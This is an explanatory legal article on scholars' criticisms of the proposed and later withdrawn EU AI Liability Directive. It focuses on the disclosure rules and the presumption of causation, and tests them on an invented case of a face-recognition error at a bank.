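# Legal scholars' criticisms of the presumption of causation in the proposed EU AI Liability Directive

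## What would a claimant have had to prove under the proposed AI Liability Directive?

The AI Liability Directive was a proposed European Union law on evidence in compensation claims for harm caused by artificial intelligence systems. The European Commission published the proposal on 28 September 2022. It would have let national courts order companies to disclose documents about certain AI systems. It would also have required courts, under set conditions, to presume that a defendant's wrongdoing had led an AI system to produce its harmful output. Legal scholars soon questioned how much this presumption of causation would help injured people.

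The proposal never became law. On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw it, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among the member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and gave formal notice on 6 October in its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025). Members of the European Parliament were still debating the issue on 22 October 2026, when Socialist and Green members asked for AI liability rules to return and a centre-right member replied that the EU already had a full rulebook, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

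Four scholars figure most in the criticism. Philipp Hacker, who holds the chair for law and ethics of the digital society at the European University Viadrina, went through the proposal clause by clause in *The European AI Liability Directives* (2023), called the Commission's approach "half-hearted" and suggested amendments. Gerhard Wagner, professor of private law and of law and economics at the Humboldt University in Berlin, doubted in *Liability Rules for the Digital Age* (2022) that Europe needed this directive at all. Gerald Spindler, a specialist in civil and internet law at Göttingen, analysed the proposal in a German law journal in 2022, and both Hacker and Wagner draw on his work. Martin Ebers is professor of IT law at the University of Tartu in Estonia.

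### Fault, strict liability and the burden of proof

When one person harms another and no contract covers the matter, liability in Europe mostly depends on fault. The claimant has to show that the defendant breached a duty of care, that she suffered damage, and that the breach caused the damage. Some national laws add another element, such as negligence. Wagner stresses that these rules apply regardless of the technology involved, so they covered horse-drawn coaches and already cover anyone who makes or uses an AI system.

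Strict liability does not depend on fault. In France and Germany, the keeper of a car is liable for road accidents whether or not anyone drove badly, and this also applies to self-driving cars. Beyond such cases, national laws differ. French law has something close to a general rule of strict liability for things, while German law lists particular dangers, including cars, aircraft and large installations that affect the environment.

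The party with the burden of proof loses if a fact stays uncertain. That party is normally the claimant, so a court that cannot tell whether the breach caused the damage dismisses the claim. A legislature can ease this burden with a rebuttable presumption, which requires the court to take a fact as true until the defendant disproves it. A full reversal of the burden goes further, because the claimant need not prove anything first to benefit from the presumption. The Commission insisted that its proposal was not a reversal. Hacker nonetheless describes the presumptions as reversing the burden "under certain circumstances". The two descriptions are compatible because the defendant carries the burden only on the presumed fact, and only once the conditions for the presumption are met.

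### The Commission's reasons

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) addresses a problem of proof. In an ordinary accident, the claimant can often trace the harm to something a person did. When the harm comes through an AI system, the system's opacity, complexity and autonomous behaviour may make it "excessively difficult, if not impossible" to show that a particular human failing produced a particular output. The directive's stated aim was to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies.

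The Commission's other argument, about business, relied on a 2020 survey by the polling firm Ipsos. Among European companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so, 43% named liability as an obstacle, making it the leading external obstacle for that group. Hacker repeats the figure for EU companies in general, which is broader than the Commission's own wording. The survey measured companies' concerns, so it is not evidence of how often injured people had lost in court.

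The Commission also feared that liability law would fragment into 27 diverging regimes. Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal had mentioned plans to clarify liability in their strategies. An economic study for the Commission estimated that harmonised rules would raise the production value of the relevant cross-border trade by 5 to 7%.

In the Commission's consultation, citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, in addition to help with proof. The European Parliament had in 2020 asked for strict liability for high-risk AI. Most business respondents called strict liability disproportionate. The Commission chose rebuttable presumptions as "the least interventionist tool" and left the question of strict liability to a review five years after the deadline for national implementing laws.

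### Three laws and what each was for

The proposal was part of a set that included the AI Act, then also a draft. The AI Act sets safety and conduct duties for AI systems, most of them for "high-risk" systems in sensitive fields such as law enforcement. These duties fall mainly on providers, who develop a system or have it developed and market it under their own name, and users, who operate it under their authority. Regulators enforce the duties, but as the Commission pointed out, the AI Act provides no compensation for people harmed by a breach.

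Claimants would have had two routes to compensation. The first, the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It dates from 1985, and the EU updated it in 2024, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* notes. The Commission's revision covered software and had its own evidence rules, but it protected only against death, personal injury, damage to privately used property and loss of data. The AI Liability Directive would have supported the second route, claims for fault under national law. Those claims can be brought against users as well as manufacturers, and in some countries they cover financial loss or the violation of personality rights, such as privacy and honour.

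For this second route, the Commission left the substantive rules to national law, which would still have defined fault and damage, chosen the standard of proof and set the amount of compensation. It explained that these concepts vary considerably between member states, and that a measure confined to evidence would fit into each system "without friction". The proposal therefore created no new right to compensation and would not have helped a claimant who had no claim under national law. Member states could also have kept or adopted rules more favourable to claimants, including strict liability.

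According to the preamble, the directive also did not need to cover cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice and a person then assessed it and acted. The Commission reasoned that the harm in such cases could be traced to a human act in the usual way.

### Article 3: asking for evidence

Article 3 applied only to high-risk systems, because the AI Act requires extensive records only for those. Someone who had not yet sued could ask a court to order disclosure only if the provider or user had refused her own request for the evidence and she gave the court enough facts and evidence to make a claim for damages plausible. A claimant in a pending case could also ask for disclosure, but could seek evidence from a provider or user she was not suing only after making all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant. At a claimant's request, the court could also order that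 evidence be preserved.

The court could order only the disclosure that was necessary and proportionate to support the claim. It had to weigh the interests of everyone concerned, particularly in protecting trade secrets, and could restrict access to sensitive documents and hearings. Article 1 and the definition of a "claim for damages" in Article 2 limit disclosure to claims based on fault. Hacker's reading that the disclosure article also covers strict liability claims conflicts with this text.

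If a defendant disobeyed a court order for evidence, Article 3(5) would have required the court to presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The defendant could have rebutted this presumption with evidence to the contrary. The presumption would not have applied if a company had only refused the injured person's own request, or if the company that disobeyed the order was not a defendant in the damages case. Scholars disagree about how much useful evidence injured people could have obtained by these means.

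### Article 4: the one link that the court presumes

The proposal distinguished two causal links between a defendant's conduct and a claimant's loss. The first runs from the breach of duty to the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, and the second runs from that output to the damage. Wagner insists on keeping them apart because Article 4 presumes only the first. The presumption does not establish the breach or that the AI system caused the harm. He writes that "everything else must be proven" unless national law offers further relief.

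Even this one link came at a price. Article 4(1) set three conditions, all of which had to be met:

- **Fault.** The claimant had proved a breach of a duty of care, or the court had presumed one under Article 3(5). The duty had to be "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred". Ignoring safety instructions would count in a claim for physical injury. Failing to file paperwork with an authority would not.
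- **Likely influence.** It had to be reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the output. The Commission's example is a system that someone operates outside its permitted area and that does damage there.
- **Damage from the output.** The claimant had proved that the output, or its absence, gave rise to the damage.

The second condition concerns the same link that the court is to presume, but with a lower degree of certainty. It requires only that the link be reasonably likely, and the presumption then satisfies whatever standard of proof national law sets. Hacker notes that the text does not say who must show this likelihood, so member states could have told their courts to investigate it on their own initiative. He expects that this would sometimes have required testimony from machine learning experts.

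One presumption could also help establish the other. If a defendant defied a disclosure order, the court would presume the breach, which would satisfy the first condition for presuming the link to the output. Wagner calls this a "cascade". The other two conditions would still have applied.

For high-risk systems, Article 4 tied the first condition to specific duties in the AI Act. The Commission and scholars writing in 2022 and 2023 cited drafts of that Act, and some article numbers have since changed. The final Act also replaces the term "users" with "deployers".

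| Duty whose breach counts | Who owes it | Draft AI Act | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the system on data of adequate quality | Provider | Article 10(2)–(4) | Article 10(2)–(4) |
| Design the system to be transparent | Provider | Article 13 | Article 13 |
| Design it so that people can oversee it | Provider | Article 14 | Article 14 |
| Reach appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Provider | Article 15 | Article 15 |
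| Correct, withdraw or recall a faulty system | Provider | Article 21 | Article 20 |
| Follow the instructions, monitor the system, suspend it where necessary | User | Article 29 | Article 26 |
| Feed in only relevant input data | User | Article 29(3) | Article 26(4) |

Draft Articles 24 and 28, which applied a provider's duties to certain other businesses, are now Article 25. In July 2024 the Commission sent Parliament and the member states a revised directive aligned with the final Act, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*.

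The list of duties for providers was closed. Under Article 4(2), a claim against a provider met the fault condition "only where" the provider had breached one of the listed duties, so breaching another duty under national law would not have triggered the presumption. In judging compliance, the court also had to take into account the provider's risk management, meaning the steps it had taken to find and reduce the system's risks. Article 4(3), on users, lacks the word "only". Wagner infers that courts could have relied on further duties from national law there, and the preamble supports him. He found it hard to justify giving providers of the riskiest systems the benefit of a closed list.

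Under Article 4(4), a defendant could also prevent the presumption from arising for a high-risk system by showing that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link herself. The Commission hoped this would reward companies for keeping good records and disclosing them.

Under Article 4(5), the presumption applied to all other AI systems only if the court found it "excessively difficult" for the claimant to prove the link. She would not have had to explain how the system worked or why that made proof hard. Hacker gives the example of a company that fails to monitor a text generator, which then posts insults about a real person on a social network. The injured person could have relied on any protective duty in EU or national law, because the closed list did not apply. But Article 3 did not apply either, so she would have had neither its disclosure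 orders nor the presumption that applied when a defendant disobeyed one.

Under Article 4(6), the presumption would have applied to people who used AI privately only if they had materially interfered with the system's operating conditions, or had been required and able to set those conditions and had failed to do so. Someone who switched on a robotic lawnmower as the manual directed would not have faced the presumption, but someone who ran it on a gravel path, where it flung a stone at a passer-by, might have. Wagner thought the paragraph had no effect, since the draft AI Act's definition of "user" excluded private activity. However, Article 4(6) uses the term "a defendant", which did not depend on that definition, and Hacker treats the paragraph as having real effect.

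Finally, Article 4(7) let every defendant rebut the presumption, in particular by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

### Ms Smith and the face recognition company

Hacker tests these rules on an invented case. A woman robs a bank, and the security cameras film her while her mask is off. The bank runs its face recognition software on the footage, which identifies the robber as very likely Ms Smith, one of the bank's customers. This output automatically freezes all of Ms Smith's assets at the bank. She misses payments, loses her home and incurs heavy penalties on her credit line. Weeks later, the match turns out to be wrong. Only 25% of the images in the software's training data showed women, and both the bank and the developer, SmartView Ltd., knew this.

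If Ms Smith sues SmartView, the provider, she must first establish that it breached a duty on the closed list, most obviously the duty in Article 10(3) of the AI Act to train on representative data. SmartView holds the training data, but she can ask for them and apply to the court under Article 3 if it refuses. If SmartView defies a disclosure order in the damages case, the court presumes the breach. If it complies, she has to pay an expert to find the imbalance in the data. She must also establish whatever else national law requires for fault, and showing that SmartView knew of the imbalance would help her do so.

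Her other tasks are easier, though not trivial. She can show from her own affairs that the false match led to the freeze, and the freeze to the eviction and the penalties. The court would have to find it reasonably likely that a shortage of women in the training data contributed to one woman being mistaken for another. It would also have to accept that the duty to use representative data is meant to protect people against this kind of damage. Her national law must also allow compensation for her losses, which are financial and don't result from injury to her body or property. Legal systems differ on whether tort law covers such losses.

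The presumption would have spared her the hardest step, which is proving that the skewed data caused this particular error. Without it, she would have to show that the software would not have picked her out if SmartView had trained it on a balanced set of images. That is difficult because even very good systems sometimes misidentify people, so a well-trained one might have misidentified her too. With the presumption, the court would accept that the skewed data caused the false match, and SmartView would have to pay for experts to try to rebut this.

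SmartView's easiest answer would be that every machine learning model makes some mistakes, so a properly trained one could have made this mistake too. Hacker argues that courts should not accept this rebuttal. It applies to practically every such model, so if it were enough, no claimant in a machine learning case could benefit from the presumption. SmartView would need evidence about this match, such as a test in which the same software, retrained on balanced images, still named Ms Smith.

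## Was it coherent to tie the presumption to breaches of the AI Act?

For most high-risk AI systems, the presumption of causation would have depended on a breach of the AI Act. There was a good case for this link. Liability for fault generally requires a court to decide what a reasonable person would have done, and few judges know how a reasonable company trains face recognition software. The AI Act defines part of what is reasonable by requiring, for example, representative training data and systems designed so that people can oversee them. As Wagner observes, courts find fault more easily when a legislature has defined the duty than when they must derive it from a general standard of care.

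The link would also have helped to enforce the AI Act. Regulators cannot examine every system, whereas an injured person has a strong reason to look for a breach. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the version updated to match the final AI Act, makes this argument. If a breach makes it easier for claimants to prove their case, companies have more reason to comply. Hacker criticised much of the design but agreed that private enforcement of the AI Act had a crucial gap, and called the presumptions an important step in the right direction.

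### AI Act duties as protective norms

A company that breaks a regulation does not automatically owe compensation to the people it harms. In Germany, it owes compensation if the rule aims to protect the injured person's interests, because section 823(2) of the German Civil Code treats the breach of such a "protective norm" as a tort separate from ordinary negligence. Some other countries have no such tort, but their courts still consider statutory duties when they decide whether a defendant was negligent.

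The proposed directive could not have been a protective norm, because it contained no rules of conduct, but Wagner argues that the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are protective norms. He considers the Act essentially product safety law because it relies on technical standards, conformity assessments and the CE mark, as EU rules for other products do. English and German courts have already accepted that product safety rules protect individuals. Wagner adds that German scholars had reached the same view of the AI Act, including Spindler in a 2022 article in the *Juristenzeitung*.

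The kinds of harm these duties protect against are harder to identify. Product safety law has traditionally covered injury and illness. The Commission's explanation of the draft AI Act also names dignity, privacy and equal treatment, so Wagner has no doubt that a provider's breach can support a claim for violation of personality rights. He is more cautious about pure economic loss. He infers from the draft's repeated mentions of banks that it covers financial harm caused by their use of AI. But he warns that courts must not use the AI Act to introduce general negligence liability for financial harm, which could expose defendants to claims of indeterminate size from an indeterminate number of people. German courts can refuse such claims because they recognise liability for breach of a protective norm only where it fits the liability system as a whole.

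This uncertainty would have affected the presumption too, because the condition in Article 4(1) about the purpose of the duty is close to the German test for a protective norm. Ms Smith, whose bank froze her assets after SmartView's software mistook her for a robber, suffered financial losses. If a German court held that the rules on training data protect people against discrimination but not against late payment penalties, she would lose both her claim for breach of a protective norm and the presumption, unless she could present the penalties as resulting from a violation of her personality rights.

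The AI Act's duties may matter in private claims even without the directive. Under the EU principle of effectiveness, national rules must not make it practically impossible to enforce EU law. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), citing the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Sanofi Pasteur*, argues that this principle might sometimes compel national courts to presume facts when they assess damages for breaches of the AI Act. Courts develop such presumptions through their own decisions and typically use them when direct evidence is unavailable.

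### The closed list for providers

Wagner objects to the closed list of providers' duties in Article 4(2) partly because it contrasts with the users' list, which he reads as open. Li and Schütte, in *The Proposed EU Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* (2024), treat the users' list as closed too, but the text of the proposal favours Wagner's reading.

The preamble also gives the European Commission's reason for the difference. The AI Act fully harmonises the requirements for high-risk systems, so member states generally cannot add their own. For users, however, the draft Act expressly preserved other duties under EU and national law. This explains why the providers' list excluded national duties, but not why it left out duties in the AI Act itself. Scholars pointed to three such omissions.

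One omitted duty is the Article 9 duty to run a risk management system. Wagner found its absence surprising, citing Spindler's 2022 article in *Computer und Recht*. The court would have had to consider risk management when judging compliance with the listed duties. The Commission presented this requirement as a response to claimants' difficulties in proving a breach, though it could equally have favoured a provider with well-kept records. A provider that had assessed no risks would not have faced the presumption for that reason alone. The claimant would still have had to show, for instance, that the system was insufficiently accurate.

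Hacker objects to the omission of Article 11, which requires providers to draw up technical documentation before they market a system. The Commission states in the preamble that a failure to file documents with an authority is not reasonably likely to influence a system's output. That is true of filing documents, but less obviously true of preparing them. According to Hacker, the documentation has to include measures of accuracy and discriminatory impact. If SmartView had measured how often its software misidentified women, it might have discovered the problem before the bank used the software. SmartView might still not have corrected it, but the presumption was meant to resolve this kind of uncertainty about what would have happened without the breach.

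The list also omits Article 5, which prohibits certain practices, such as some forms of social scoring. Wagner suggests that the duties for high-risk systems exist partly to implement these prohibitions, and that a claimant who proved a prohibited practice should therefore be able to use Article 4. Hacker answers that a prohibited system may be well designed, in which case its provider has breached none of the listed duties. If the legislature did not adopt strict liability for prohibited systems, he wanted courts to irrebuttably presume both fault and causation.

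Hacker is right about the text, but the omission would have mattered less than it seems. The fault in such a case is using the system at all. Without that use, the system would have produced no output, so the claimant could usually have proved this causal link without a presumption.

Wagner partly defends the closed list. Article 15 of the AI Act requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and he thinks these terms are broad enough to capture the standard of care that tort law already imposes. Much careless development produces an inaccurate or insecure system, so a claimant could often have relied on Article 15 where a more specific duty was missing.

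This defence works less well for duties that arise after a sale. German tort law requires manufacturers to monitor their products on the market, but the only such duties on the providers' list are to correct, withdraw or recall a system. A provider that never looked for faults might not have learned that it had anything to correct.

Relying on Article 15 is also in tension with one aim of the link to the AI Act, which was to spare courts from asking what a reasonable provider would have done. Wagner himself calls the article's requirements "as vague as they can be" and says that they urgently need technical standards to specify them. Until such standards exist, a judge applying Article 15 has to ask what level of accuracy a reasonable provider would have achieved.

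### Human oversight comes after the output

Hacker found another flaw when he considered Ms Smith's claim against the bank. The bank froze her assets automatically, without anyone checking the match. Hacker expects that SmartView's instructions would have required a human check, since providers have an interest in shifting or sharing liability. If so, the bank breached its duty as a user to follow them.

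The court would then presume that this breach caused the system's output. But the output is the false match, which the software produced before any human check would have happened. The bank can therefore rebut the presumption by replying that the software would have named Ms Smith with or without a check. She needs to prove that an employee would have noticed the mistake and prevented the freeze. Article 4 does not help her do that, because it does not presume a link between the breach and the damage.

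The presumption might not even have applied to her claim. Article 4(1) required it to be reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output, and the lack of a later check could not have influenced an earlier match.

Hacker considers two ways around the problem and rejects both:

- Earlier checks might have shown that the software performed badly on women, and the developer might have corrected it before the robbery. Hacker finds this far-fetched.
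- An employee might have spotted the false match, had the software redesigned on the spot and obtained a correct result. Hacker calls this deeply implausible.

He dismisses the earlier checks too quickly. Users also had to monitor high-risk systems and suspend them where necessary. If the bank had already seen several false matches of women and had suspended the software, as it should have, the software would not have produced the match with Ms Smith. But she would need evidence of those earlier errors, and her complaint would then be about the bank's failure to suspend the software, not the missing check.

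The flaw also affects two of the providers' duties. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design systems that people can oversee, but that oversight again happens after the output. Article 13 requires transparency, and users may receive some explanations only after the system has produced a result. Hacker accepts that the presumption could work for Article 13 if clearer explanations would have led the developers to notice the problem and redesign the model, but it fails if only the user would have spotted the error.

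The Commission had a possible answer in Recital 15, the part of the preamble that leaves out harm caused by a person who assessed an AI system's advice and acted on it. Hacker takes this to imply that claimants need no presumption when oversight fails, and he disagrees for two reasons:

- It may be just as difficult to prove that poor oversight caused the damage, because there are no settled standards for proper oversight.
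- If Recital 15 excluded these cases, the reference to users' duties in Article 4(3) would be largely pointless.

The difficulty of proof is a good reason to extend the presumption. The claim that Article 4(3) would be pointless is too strong, because the provision also covers feeding in irrelevant data and failing to suspend a system, both of which can affect the output. Recital 15 does not describe Ms Smith's case very well, because nobody at the bank assessed the software's result before the freeze.

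Li and Schütte give a medical example of how hard it would have been to draw this line. A patient suffers harm after a hospital uses an AI diagnostic tool. In their view, the directive would cover a claim against a doctor who got bad advice by using the tool wrongly, but not against one who misjudged the advice. They think it would also cover a claim against the hospital for lack of supervision. If Hacker is right, the presumption would help with that claim only if better supervision could have changed the tool's output.

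Hacker's solution was to presume that the user's failure of oversight had caused the damage. The European Commission did not adopt it in the July 2024 update, which kept the link between fault and output, Recital 15 and the closed list for providers. The changes to Article 4 were mostly adjustments to the final AI Act:

- Users' input data had to be "sufficiently representative" as well as relevant.
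- Failing to monitor a system, or to suspend it where appropriate, became a separate item on the users' list.
- The users' list cited paragraphs 1, 4 and 5 of Article 26 of the final AI Act, but not paragraph 2, which requires users to assign oversight to competent people.

### Categories designed for another purpose

The proposal also took its definition of a high-risk system from the AI Act. Hacker argues that this confuses two kinds of risk, because the AI Act addresses risk to society as a whole, whereas a compensation claim concerns harm to one person. He imagines an AI application that threatens serious harm to only five people in a society of one million. Regulators might reasonably decide that the total risk is too small for the high-risk category, but those five people still need an effective remedy. Under the proposal, they would have faced the harder conditions that applied to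 systems outside that category.

Hacker's real-world examples come from drafts of the AI Act, and the Act as adopted in 2024 changes the picture for only one of them:

| System | Hacker's concern in 2023 | AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | The Council's draft did not class it as high-risk | Generally high-risk where permitted; banned in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons |
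| Insurance pricing | Only life and health insurance counted as high-risk | Unchanged |
| Autonomous vehicles | Formally high-risk, but exempt from the Act's core duties | Still largely exempt; the EU's vehicle legislation is to take the Act's requirements into account |

Hacker concluded that the proposal's references to AI Act duties would not apply to autonomous vehicles, but this example is not fully convincing. The closed list in Article 4(2) covered only high-risk systems "subject to the requirements" of the AI Act, so a claimant injured by an exempt vehicle could arguably have relied on the general rule in Article 4(1). That rule accepted any suitable duty in EU or national law, including, in Hacker's view, duties developed by courts. He acknowledges that every EU country has liability rules for owners and drivers, but he wants the cost to pass from motor insurers to manufacturers,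 because manufacturers control the risks.

Hacker has similar doubts about borrowing the AI Act's definition of AI. The Commission justified the presumption by the opacity of AI systems. However, conventional software with thousands of variables can be just as opaque, while the draft definition probably covered simple statistical tools such as linear regression. Hacker would have preferred rules for complex software in general, or rules tied directly to risks such as opacity. He also notes that some companies advertise ordinary software as AI, which could lead claimants to sue under the wrong rules. He therefore proposed allowing lawsuits under the AI liability rules against anyone who publicly claims to use AI.

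Borrowed definitions can also change during legislative negotiations, as the dispute over private users shows. Wagner used the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act when he concluded that Article 4(6) had no effect. Hacker used the Council's later draft, which defined "user" to include consumers. The final Act again excludes personal, non-professional activity from the definition of a "deployer".

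This restored the basis for Wagner's objection, but the wording of Article 4(6) still did not depend on that definition. Li and Schütte likewise conclude that the directive would have covered harm caused by non-professionals. The preamble to the Commission's 2024 update refers to "non-professional" deployers, although the AI Act's definition of a deployer rules them out.

### One breach, different results in different countries

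The AI Act imposes the same duties throughout the EU, but in some countries a breach counts as fault only if the defendant was also culpable. Li and Schütte read Article 4(1) as accepting a breach alone as fault when presuming causation, but still requiring the claimant to prove fault in full under national law for the claim itself.

Suppose SmartView defied a disclosure order, so that the court presumed a breach of its duties on data quality. This would establish fault in a country that equates breach with fault, but where the law also requires culpability, Ms Smith would still have to prove that SmartView was to blame. Hacker also accepts that member states could have required culpability. Li and Schütte conclude that the relief for claimants could have been very limited. This seems right for countries that require culpability, though even there the presumption of causation would have spared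 claimants from proving the link between the fault and the AI system's output.

Spindler (2024), in *Different Approaches for Liability of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the proposal relied mostly on national liability law and argues for a stricter model. The differences between national laws predate the proposal, but they weaken the argument that tying liability to the AI Act would have given companies and claimants common rules across Europe.

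Ms Smith is also a customer of the bank, which matters because the directive covered only non-contractual claims. Li and Schütte explain that French law generally bars a party to a contract from suing the other in tort over a matter the contract covers, whereas German law lets the claimant choose. Ms Smith could therefore have sued the bank in tort in Germany and tried to use the directive, but in France she would probably have had to sue for breach of contract, without the directive's rules on evidence. She had no contract with SmartView, so her claim against it would not have faced this obstacle in either country.

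## Would disclosure and the presumption have made claims workable?

A claimant would usually have needed both disclosure under Article 3 and the presumption of causation under Article 4. The presumption would have applied only once she had proved fault or the court had presumed it, and most evidence of fault is in the company's own files. Ms Smith, for example, cannot count the women in SmartView's training data unless SmartView lets her see it. She could have asked a court to order disclosure under Article 3, but how much this helped her would have depended on how SmartView responded to the order.

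### If the company disobeyed

If SmartView defied an order to produce the training data, it could set off what Wagner calls a "cascade", in which the court would presume the breach and then, if the other conditions of Article 4(1) were met, presume that the breach caused the false match. Ms Smith would not have to prove these two facts, which are the hardest to prove from outside the company.

Grozdanovski, a legal scholar at the University of Liège, doubts in *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives* that the sequence works. He reads Article 4 as requiring the claimant to prove the same fault that the court has just presumed, even though the defendant has withheld the evidence. But Article 4(1) accepts presumed fault. Article 4(2) supports him better, because it requires a claimant suing a provider to have "demonstrated" a breach of a listed duty. Read literally, this would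 stop the sequence in every claim against a provider. But disclosure orders existed only for high-risk systems, and claims about those systems fell under Article 4(2) or the similarly worded Article 4(3). The literal reading would therefore have left the mention of presumed fault in Article 4(1) with almost no use, so Wagner's reading is the better one.

Grozdanovski also asks how a claimant who has seen none of the evidence could show that the fault probably influenced the output. Ms Smith has a fair answer, since a shortage of women in the data would fit the misidentification of a woman. The question is harder to answer in Grozdanovski's own example, in which asylum seekers from one country notice that authorities using a biometric identification system keep refusing them. They know the pattern of refusals but nothing about the system. A court could presume a breach and still have little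 basis for deciding whether it probably influenced the refusals.

He also considers the presumption of breach unfair, comparing it to inferring an eating disorder from a skipped lunch. This underrates defendants' protection, because SmartView would have faced the presumption only if it defied a court order, and could still have rebutted it. Hacker defends the rule as a deterrent to delaying tactics. He also notes that EU discrimination law is stricter in one respect. Under the EU Court of Justice's *Meister* judgment, a mere refusal to give information can count against the alleged discriminator, whereas under the proposal a refusal would have had this effect only if it defied a court order.

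### If the company obeyed

A well-advised company would normally have obeyed a disclosure order. Hacker makes this point about the similar rules in the proposed Product Liability Directive, arguing that some disclosure is better for a defendant than a presumption against it, and that defendants have an incentive to overwhelm claimants with inconclusive data. Article 3 of the AI Liability Directive created the same incentive. The court had to limit disclosure to what was necessary, but training data can be vast even when the defendant adds nothing irrelevant.

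The claimant would then have to find evidence of a breach in the files. According to Hacker, even an expert would have to search through a great deal of material to tell whether training data were relevant, representative and free of errors. He connects this with the economist Kenneth Arrow's paradox of information, in which a buyer cannot judge what information is worth until she has paid for it. Ms Smith would have to pay the expert before she knew whether there was a breach. The presumption of causation would save her the cost of a further opinion on whether the skewed data caused this particular match, but not the cost of the first opinion on whether there was a breach.

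Part of the problem is that the AI Act's documents are written for developers, consultants and regulators, not for the consumers, lawyers and judges who need them in court. Hacker wants companies to provide additional information that a lawyer experienced in IT law could understand. This would make it cheaper to decide whether a case is worth pursuing, but it would not settle a dispute about the data, since the claimant could hardly rely on the defendant's own summary. Hacker also calls for better access to litigation funding.

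Hacker's more ambitious remedy is to let the court presume a breach in two more situations, which he takes from the product liability proposal:

- **The system violates a mandatory safety requirement.** This would add little, because proving such a violation is nearly the same as proving a breach.
- **The system obviously malfunctions.** This would transform Ms Smith's case. Hacker argues that naming the wrong person is an obvious malfunction, so she could establish a presumed breach without examining the training data. It would help much less with credit scores or predictions of job performance, because there is usually no "true" score with which to compare the result.

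A company that complied with a disclosure order might also have benefited from Article 4(4), which withheld the presumption from claimants who could reasonably prove the causal link themselves. SmartView could hand over its files and then argue that Ms Smith had the evidence and could hire an expert to interpret it. Hacker rejects this reading, though he cannot entirely rule it out. The preamble aims to spare claimants unnecessary expense, and its examples of accessible evidence are documentation and logs, not outside experts. Grozdanovski, however, assumes that Article 4(4) refers to expert evidence, such as published reports on a system's known biases.

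If experts the claimant could hire counted as accessible expertise, a company could have avoided both presumptions by disclosing everything, and the claimant would have had to prove causation at her own expense. In *AI Liability*, a policy brief from the German think tank cep, Kullas and Harta (2024) see a problem for defendants too, who would have had to prove what the claimant could obtain, even though the claimant knows this far better. They also criticize the proposal for not explaining what "sufficient" evidence or "reasonable" access meant.

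### Obtaining an order in the first place

To obtain a disclosure order, a claimant had to pass the plausibility test. Hacker accepts that companies need some protection from vexatious suits and from attempts to obtain trade secrets. But he points out that a similar threshold in discrimination law often overwhelms claimants, even though they need only present facts that suggest discrimination to shift the burden of proof to the defendant.

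Ms Smith would probably have met the threshold because the false match is easy to show. Grozdanovski describes a job applicant who might not have met it. The applicant suspects that a recruiter's software is biased against his ethnic group, but needs information about the shortlisted candidates to support his claim. Under *Meister*, recruiters do not have to disclose such information to unsuccessful applicants. A court might therefore have refused his request, or granted it because recruitment software counts as high-risk under the AI Act. Grozdanovski expected national courts to differ on this.

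The proposal did not define plausibility. Kullas and Harta report that in 2023 Germany's Federal Court of Justice, applying a similar rule on competition claims, required "a certain probability" based on concrete evidence, but not an overwhelming one. If courts elsewhere had taken this approach, the threshold might have been modest. Hacker would have set a lower threshold, requiring only evidence of damage and of an AI system's involvement. For claimants who compete with the defendant, he would have kept the plausibility test and protected trade secrets especially strictly.

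Disclosure was also limited to evidence "at the disposal" of the defendant. An outsider cannot easily know what a company has, and a provider that never measured its system's accuracy has no measurements to disclose. Hacker, citing Spindler, would have extended the duty to evidence that the law requires the company to have. A provider that had not measured accuracy or discriminatory effects as the AI Act requires would have had to do so for the court case. Without this change, a provider with no records might have avoided both the disclosure order and the presumption, because the duty to prepare technical documentation was not on the closed list in Article 4(2).

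Hacker also wanted claimants to be able to request disclosure from the court that would hear the main case, usually the one where the damage occurred. Otherwise a consumer might have had to hire foreign lawyers just to find out whether she had a case.

But he considers the restriction to high-risk systems the biggest problem. He argues that it would have spared other companies little, because the new product liability rules would expose them to disclosure anyway. He proposed extending Article 3 at least to autonomous vehicles, emotion recognition and insurance pricing where the AI Act did not class them as high-risk. Kullas and Harta, who are otherwise wary of the disclosure rules, thought extending them to all AI systems was worth considering, since claimants face the same difficulties there. But a general extension would have helped claimants less than it might seem, because companies that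 no law requires to keep records may have few to disclose.

### Protection for defendants

Wagner was not worried that Article 3 would bring American-style pre-trial discovery to Europe. He argued that the plausibility test alone would reduce the risk of abusive orders to an acceptable level. The losing party in European litigation also generally pays the winner's costs, which discourages people from suing just to extract a settlement. He noted too that the article followed an established EU model, the disclosure rule for intellectual property cases. Spindler was less confident about the parallel rule in the product liability proposal.

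Article 3 also allowed requests before any lawsuit. Kullas and Harta point out that such a request carries less financial risk than a lawsuit, which weakens Wagner's argument about costs. A competitor could use one to learn about a rival's product. Wagner's other safeguard, the plausibility test, would still have applied, but its strength depended on an undefined term. The rule on costs also deters people with genuine claims, particularly if they have to sue before they know what the files contain.

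Kullas and Harta's other objections concern the fairness of the procedure and the powers of the member states:

- **Only defendants had to disclose.** They consider this contrary to equality of arms, the principle that both sides in a trial should have comparable procedural opportunities. EU rules on competition damages and collective actions let defendants request evidence too.
- **Courts had to be able to order disclosure before a lawsuit.** The EU's directive on competition damages does not require this, and Kullas and Harta regard it as a disproportionate intrusion on national procedure.
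- **The directive fixed the penalty for disobedience.** They would have required only effective, proportionate and dissuasive sanctions, and let each country choose them.
- **The legal basis was doubtful.** The Commission relied on its power to harmonise the internal market, but they doubt that rules of evidence remove trade barriers or noticeable distortions of competition.

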